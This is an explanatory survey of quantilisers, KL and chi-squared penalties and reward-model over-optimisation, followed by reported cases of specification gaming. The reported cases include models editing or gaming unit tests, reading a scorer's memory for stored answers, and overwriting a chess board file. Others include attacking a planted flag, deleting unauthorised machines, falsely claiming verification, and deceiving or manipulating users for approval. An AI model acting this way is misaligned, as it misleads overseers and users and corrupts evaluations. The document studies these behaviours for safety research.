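Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the probability makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before. (An action on the borderline may gain less.) If $Q$ is the quantiliser's distribution, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{and so} \quad E_Q[\text{cost}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, E_D[\text{cost}],$$

where the cost of an action is any harm that the utility function leaves out. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

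Suppose that one time in a thousand, people take an action that games the proxy. This action has the highest proxy score, but its true value is −1,000. The other actions have true values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the proxy scores them correctly.

| Agent | Probability of the gamed action | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 0.1% | 49 |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 1% | 84 |
| 0.01-quantiliser | 10% | −10 |
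| Maximiser | 100% | −1,000 |

The best $q$ here is about 0.15. But a designer can work that out only if she knows how harmful and how common the gamed action is, and if she knew that, she could probably rule the action out directly.

Quantilising is a form of *satisficing*, which means settling for something good enough. An ordinary satisficer might build a maximiser, since that would probably produce a good enough result. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if people would rarely do so.

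### What the bound assumes

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected them. The difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe enough to sample from in this way. If the base distribution gives a disastrous action a probability of 1 in 100, a 0.01-quantiliser may take that action every time. A designer who learns the base distribution from examples of human behaviour therefore has to estimate the probabilities of rare actions accurately, and these actions have the fewest examples.

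The bound on cost also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as an explicit reward $U$ plus a hidden reward $I$, and supposes that $I$ averages at least $-k$ over a set of human demonstrations. If $I$ is never positive, the quantiliser's expected performance is at least

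$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose half the demonstrations have a hidden reward of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden reward of -1,000. The hidden rewards average zero, so the demonstrations look fine on average, but the tenth with the highest explicit reward might all have hidden losses. Carey proves that if the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

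Repeated choices weaken the protection further. If a harmful plan takes three steps, each with a base probability of 0.01, people would carry out the whole plan one time in a million. If the steps score highly, an agent that quantilises each step at $q = 0.1$ carries out the plan one time in a thousand, and at $q = 0.01$ it does so every time. The designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once, to whole policies, but then needs a trustworthy distribution over policies.

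Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks where the proxy was easy to game. One task rewarded a car for being far to the right, although it had to reach a finishing line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third rewarded a pinball player for its score, although Carey didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned by imitating the human attempts with the best proxy scores. They did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy, which gamed it in all three tasks. A 0.01-quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

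### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a softer limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model kept apologising, and the training run collapsed.

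To discourage this, developers usually penalise the trained policy $\pi$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the same model before this stage of training. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies are the same. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$, using natural logarithms. Training then maximises

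$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often estimate the penalty separately for each token (a word or part of a word), while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses a $\beta$ of only 0.005, but it also limits the optimisation by stopping training after 600 steps.

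A limit on KL divergence allows more gaming than a quantiliser does. A 0.1-quantiliser has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, from its base distribution, and takes the gamed action in the table at most 1% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could take it 43% of the time, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an action becomes. Making a rare action hundreds of times as likely therefore adds relatively little to the divergence.

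### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away from its reference. The experiment needed too many labels to collect from people, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

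They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, they fitted the gold score with the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

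The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the penalty). Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the policy is no better than the one it started from.

The same pattern appears when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second curve fits the verdicts of a language model judge, GPT-4, well. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing to exploit, didn't remove the decline.

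Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a question makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

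$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of those answers are relevant, and the best of $n$ normally distributed values is around $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$. If $M$ is 300,000 and one answer in a thousand is relevant, the second limit is about 6.4. Moving further than that from the reference policy can't raise the ceiling, but it lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors more.

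They checked the dependence on $M$ with a gold model that had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and proxies that had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in $M$ accounted for 57.1%.

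More data therefore helps, but slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%. The curve's exact form is less certain, since $\log M$ fits the smallest proxies almost as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Like Gao's, these experiments use a model in place of people. They also select or reweight answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real training to future work.

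### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

These results all concern how far a policy can safely move. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL divergence can be too much. For any reward level and any divergence above zero, some policy within that divergence achieves a higher average proxy reward.

The policy copies the reference nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous error. Suppose again that the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy and is independent of the target. The new policy makes errors above some threshold more likely and changes nothing else:

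| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 20 | 0.08 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 0.00015 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 2,000 | 0.00003 |

The average target value is the same in every row. In the last row, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.00003, but its average proxy reward is 2,000 higher. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that divergence could raise its average by less than 0.01.

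A 0.1-quantiliser couldn't do this, because it can make an event at most 10 times as likely, and in the last row an event becomes a trillion times as likely.

When the target and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the target has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected target value without limit, much as a stricter threshold did. Whether weakening the penalty helps therefore depends largely on which kind of error real reward models have. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most of these tests, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

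Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The chat model would almost never produce the highest-scoring string they found. Producing it in 1% of answers would take a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. The tests also measured the reward, not the error, although a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely.

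If reward models are light-tailed, it is puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall at all. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent of the target, for example because the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse. They also say the models in Gao's experiments may have had heavier tails.

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Training might well increase the target value along with the reward and the divergence. A designer can also rule the problem out by capping the reward, but this is risky. Financial returns, for example, really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

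### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition of reward hacking than Skalse and colleagues, who count any disagreement between two rewards as hacking. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if their correlation is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Reward hacking happens when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the base policy is human driving, and the hacking policy stops a car indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which people hardly ever do.

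Their penalty compares the policies' *occupancy measures*, while the usual one compares their choices at each decision. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so it reflects which situations the policy leads to as well as how it acts in them. Suppose a driver on the ramp waits each second with probability 0.5 and otherwise merges. Raising this probability to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of only 0.37 per decision, but the chance of waiting 20 seconds in a row rises from one in a million to 12%.

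They also replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2 = E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm, so it becomes very large when a policy makes a rare event common. A 0.1-quantiliser has a chi-squared divergence of 9 from its base distribution. The policy with the same KL divergence that took the gamed action 43% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 186. In the three rows of the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100, 100 and a million.

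The penalty comes from a theorem. Write $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ for the changes in true and proxy reward relative to the base policy, each in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proxy is the sum of $r$ times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has variance $1 - r^2$, so moving away from the base policy can change the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any rise in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

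Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 1, the true reward rises by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the new policy may be worse than the base. The method therefore has the agent maximise the lower bound, which means subtracting a penalty of $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this keeps the policy closer to the base when the correlation is weak.

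Kwa and colleagues credit Laidlaw and colleagues with showing that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective. They add that their own theorem also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so comparing occupancy measures instead of actions isn't enough unless the divergence changes too. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robot planners that search for actions with a high learned reward, cites work showing that penalties based on chi-squared divergence give guarantees that KL penalties cannot.

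The theorem requires finite standard deviations, so it doesn't apply when the error has a tail of $1/x^2$. The designer also has to know $r$, and estimating it takes some reliable measurements of the true reward. Like the quantiliser's bound, the guarantee is relative to the base policy, so if the base policy is poor, the optimised policy may be poor too.

### What the limits cost

These methods can't distinguish a harmful surprise from a useful one. If one action in a million would solve an unsolved problem, a 0.1-quantiliser takes it at most one time in 100,000. To find it reliably, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million, which is safe only if the base distribution contains no high-scoring disaster as common as the solution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation is probably not worth its drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's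 planning everywhere, including where the proxy is sound. The paper presents shortening the horizon over which training rewards an agent as a more promising approach, which leaves performance on short tasks intact.

That judgement seems right for tasks where the value comes from doing what people can't, but it is less convincing where ordinary competence is enough. In the table of quantilisers, choosing from the top tenth of human behaviour gained most of the available value.

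A designer could also loosen the limit gradually and stop when tests reveal a problem. *Embedded Agency* cautions that the four Goodhart effects tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, and that the adversarial one is especially hard to see in advance because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over.

Limits of this kind work best against strange behaviour, such as building an arm to press a shutdown button or covering a camera with pictures of diamonds. But many ways of changing a condition are ordinary, such as a surgeon turning down risky patients or a programmer reassuring colleagues.

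In the concert bar example, suppose human door staff give wristbands to 10% of the customers who look under age and refuse the rest. Under the robot's original rewards, giving a wristband scores higher than refusing. A 0.1-quantiliser that decides about one customer at a time keeps only the top-scoring tenth of what staff do, so it gives a wristband to every one of these customers, as the maximiser did. The bound on cost still holds, but it allows ten times the staff's rate of 10%, which is 100%.

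Quantilising whole nights works better. If 100 such customers arrive and the staff decide independently, a typical night has about 10 wristbands for them, and the top tenth of nights average about 15. But the figure of 15 depends on all the staff behaving alike. If nine employees in ten never give these customers a wristband and the tenth always does, the average is still about 10, but the top tenth of nights are the ones when all 100 customers get a wristband.

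Changing the condition the reward depends on avoids this. Under the policy counterfactual, refusing these customers scores higher than giving them a wristband, so the robot refuses no matter how hard it optimises.

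## Specification gaming in trained systems

The behaviour of the robot at the concert bar was calculated, but researchers usually learn what a trained system does by watching it. They call behaviour that satisfies a stated objective but not its purpose *specification gaming*. In most reported cases, a system passes a test without doing what the test was supposed to check.

### Early cases

Bird and Layzell described a well-known case in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary search, which keeps the best designs of each generation and varies them, to look for an electronic circuit that oscillates. One successful circuit worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

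*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 case involving an evolutionary search for ways to land an aircraft in a simulator. The search produced a force so large that it caused an overflow error and counted as zero, which earned a perfect score.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

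*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on people's judgements of short video clips. In one trial, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Like an agent with a delusion box, it changed what the judges saw without moving the object.

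These systems had no way of knowing what their designers wanted. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played. Current language models can often describe the designer's purpose correctly, so it is harder to explain why they game a test.

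### Tests that no honest answer can pass

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, which run it on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. Passing a test doesn't normally show whether a model solved the problem or found a way around the test. Zhong and colleagues removed this ambiguity by writing tests that correct code must fail.

"ImpossibleBench" took tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs from large software projects. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the written description. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so that a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the test for 4 and adds one that expects 5 for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both.

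In the main experiments, the researchers told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were flawed, so any pass broke the instructions. To make sure the SWE-bench tests were impossible, they ran them on the known correct repair and on the unrepaired code. They discarded any task that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 in each version. They also had 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version, but no standard solutions to check them with.

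OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so difficulty doesn't seem to drive the cheating.

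Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that detected which test was running, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer the second time. GPT-5 once created a string type that compared as equal to any other string, which let it pass a test that required two different error codes from the same object. OpenAI's models used a mixture of methods, while Claude models mostly edited the tests.

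When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance. Read-only access stopped the test edits that Claude models relied on, but not subtler ways of cheating.

Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to look for cheating in records of what the tested models did. The Claude models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One cheating model escaped notice by claiming that its change kept the software compatible with older versions. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented this excuse or misunderstood the task.

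### Chess and research tasks

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in more than a third of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in about a tenth. The researchers could see these attempts in the models' commands, some of which overwrote the file that stored the position of the pieces. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

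The instruction was to win, so a model might have assumed that controlling the computer was part of the challenge. METR's cases are harder to excuse this way. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and a scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the scoring system's memory for that answer and returned it without calculating anything. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

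METR found specification gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. Models could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have given them the idea of exploiting it and made that easier. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran the model with different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the higher rate.

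These rates may be too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run on the tasks where it had found a problem. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so a high score there isn't suspicious. For those tasks, METR used another model to flag runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, the methods found five cases in total, but only two of those were found by both.

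### Scoring a model that cheats

Gaming has since become common enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests.

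| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 40 without cheating, cheats in 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the 30 cheating attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

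Discarding attempts in which the model cheated lets the model's behaviour determine which attempts count. If the model cheats mainly when it would otherwise fail, discarding those attempts removes failures and inflates its success rate, much as a police force raises its clearance rate by not recording unsolved crimes. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

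METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of rival models. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems the most sensible rule for someone who wants to know what work the model will deliver, but is less suitable for estimating what the model could do if it tried.

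### A planted shortcut

In August 2026, METR reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then built a test for this kind of behaviour and described it in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026).

The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in the software that ran the exercise, outside the system the model was supposed to attack. Reaching this flag took about as much effort as some of the easier exercises. At its highest reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of attempts (OpenAI's launch announcement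 gives 48%). GPT-6 Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on planted flags like these, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that the effects of this training extend to tasks it didn't cover. However, the result comes from the model's developer and covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise. Astra did less well in another OpenAI test, in which models should have respected barriers such as a refused login. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

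### Learners that change what they have to predict

A system can also improve its score by changing the world it will face later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behaviour changes their future inputs. For example, a news service that predicts what its readers will click can improve its predictions by learning more about the readers or by making them more predictable.

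In the simplest experiment, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, and is penalized by the square of each error. The best guess is zero for both. But whenever the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that always guesses zero loses 2 points a round on average. One that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number loses about 1.25 points a round on that number and, after the first round, nothing on the other. It guesses the second number less accurately to make the other easier to predict, which isn't what the designers intended.

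Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did this, because each adjustment reduced only the present error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess high had easier numbers to predict later, so the method copied them. Many learners now gave up accuracy to change what they had to predict, even though guesses were scored the same way as before.

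Another experiment produced the same behaviour without a population. At each step, an agent can "cooperate", which costs it 0.5 now and brings it 1 at the next step, or "defect", which does neither. The designers want an agent that considers only its present reward, since such an agent has no reason to influence the future. It should always defect. The reward also depends on the previous action:

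| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns a higher present reward in both rows. But in three of five runs, agents trained by Q-learning to maximize only the present reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, for an average reward close to −0.5, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, for an average close to 0. Q-learning therefore assigns cooperating a higher value, because cooperating now is a sign that the agent cooperated last time. The agent favors the action that is evidence of a higher reward over the action that causes one, although nobody designed it to reason that way.

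Krueger and colleagues built a simple model of a news recommender. In the model, showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

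The service's predictions become more accurate if readers come to like what it shows them. Average accuracy also rises if unpredictable readers leave, because they are no longer counted, just as a surgeon's average results improve when the surgeon turns away risky patients. The researchers built both effects into the model, so it shows how a training method can exploit them but not how strong they are in real news services.

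The proposed remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple experiments, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was frequent. The remedy didn't work well in the news model.

### Users who are easy to please

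*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns directly from its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and approved of answers that encouraged it, and within a few rounds of training the model was giving such answers.

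Real users probably wouldn't all reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users who did. A model that treated everyone alike would have scored worse by encouraging harmful habits, because the other 98% would have marked it down. But each conversation included some background about the user, and the model learned to use it to encourage the 2% while giving the others ordinary, sensible advice. It did this even when the background didn't say that those users were gullible.

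Such behaviour is easy to miss. If the model harms only those 2%, a random sample of 100 conversations contains about two harmful ones. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the one they started with. They detected the change by having another model judge conversations like those used in training.

They also tried to prevent it by adding ordinary safety examples, but this didn't help much, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that a judge considered harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

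In these settings, the model mostly wins users' approval without helping them. In another setting, it comes closer to changing the world to fit its goal. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks and push users to try it. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did no experiments with real users.

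### Which routes have strong evidence

There is strong evidence that trained systems pass tests without serving the tests' purpose. Several groups have used different kinds of tests and found this in widely used models. One of these tests, ImpossibleBench, is designed so that a model cannot pass honestly.

The evidence that systems change the world to fit their goals is weaker. Researchers trained real learners, but in small or simulated worlds built to reward the change. These experiments show that systems trained with common methods can learn to exploit such an incentive, but they don't show how often deployed systems do so. The frequency would also be much harder to measure. A reviewer can read a program and see that it copies a stored answer, but to show that a news service changed its readers' tastes, she would need to know what they would have liked without it.

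The argument that agents will sort outcomes so that only the good ones count rests mainly on theory. The news model that lost most types of reader is close to an empirical example, but the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button is still a result about ideal agents. The work on agents that manipulate a shutdown button or choose which parent to ask about their goals is also largely theoretical, with experiments only in small grid worlds.

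### Intent, misreading or a faulty test

Even when the behaviour is well documented, people disagree about how to interpret it. A model that games a test might know that it is acting against the user's wishes, or it might have misunderstood the task. The test might also be flawed.

OpenAI's explanation is closest to misreading. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes most such behaviour in coding to the model being eager to finish the task and reading instructions so permissively that it treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one incident, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking.

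Permissive reading might explain why a model takes a shortcut, but not why it gives a false account of its work, as happened in another incident in the same report. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that it had calculated and verified an equation. It had done neither, and its script assigned the expected answer. According to OpenAI, the model knew this when it made the change.

To test whether o3 cheats because it misreads the user's intention, METR showed it the plan to search for the stored answer and asked whether the plan did what the user intended. The model answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted. METR concludes that models can often recognise this behaviour as cheating and do it anyway.

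A model may be able to judge a plan when asked about it, even if it didn't consider the question while planning. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is more direct evidence of what it considered. METR built a classifier to detect plans to game a task, and OpenAI ran it on part of o3's hidden reasoning. In the flagged cases that METR read, the hidden reasoning closely matched what the model had written openly about its strategy.

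A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of why it acted. After Williams and colleagues trained their model to encourage harmful habits, its reasoning almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They compare this to how people rationalize what they already want to do, but draw no firm conclusions about the model's intent.

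Almost every case involves a faulty test, since a perfect test would leave nothing to game, but the fault doesn't explain why a model exploits it. The people who tried METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in the way the models did. The comparison isn't perfect, because people did occasionally cheat by starting the clock late, which the models couldn't do.

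Some specification gaming looks more like habit than planning. In one METR task, models often tried to read the answers to programming problems from files that didn't contain any. METR counted these attempts as gaming because training might have taught them. METR also notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests. If they still try to raise those scores, they may have learned to in training environments that resemble the tests.

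The setting may also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how people would grade or monitor it much more often in some tests, especially impossible coding tasks, than in simulations of ordinary use, where such reasoning was very rare. A model that recognises an artificial puzzle may treat it as a game and behave worse than it would on a real task, or it may notice that people are checking and behave better. The rates from ImpossibleBench and the planted flags are therefore not direct estimates of misconduct in everyday use.

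On present evidence, misreading explains some cases but not o3's ten answers or the false claim about the equation. In those cases, the model could identify the problem and went ahead anyway. This does not show that it had a lasting goal of deceiving anyone.

### Changing the instructions

If models game tests because they misunderstand what people want, clearer instructions should help, and in one ImpossibleBench experiment they did. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

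Under the loosest instructions, the model had to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so part of the 92% could reflect a contradictory request. But the contradiction can't explain all of it, because both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under another version that left out the demand to pass the tests.

Giving models an acceptable way to fail also reduced cheating in some of them. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a conflicting SWE-bench task by calling for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

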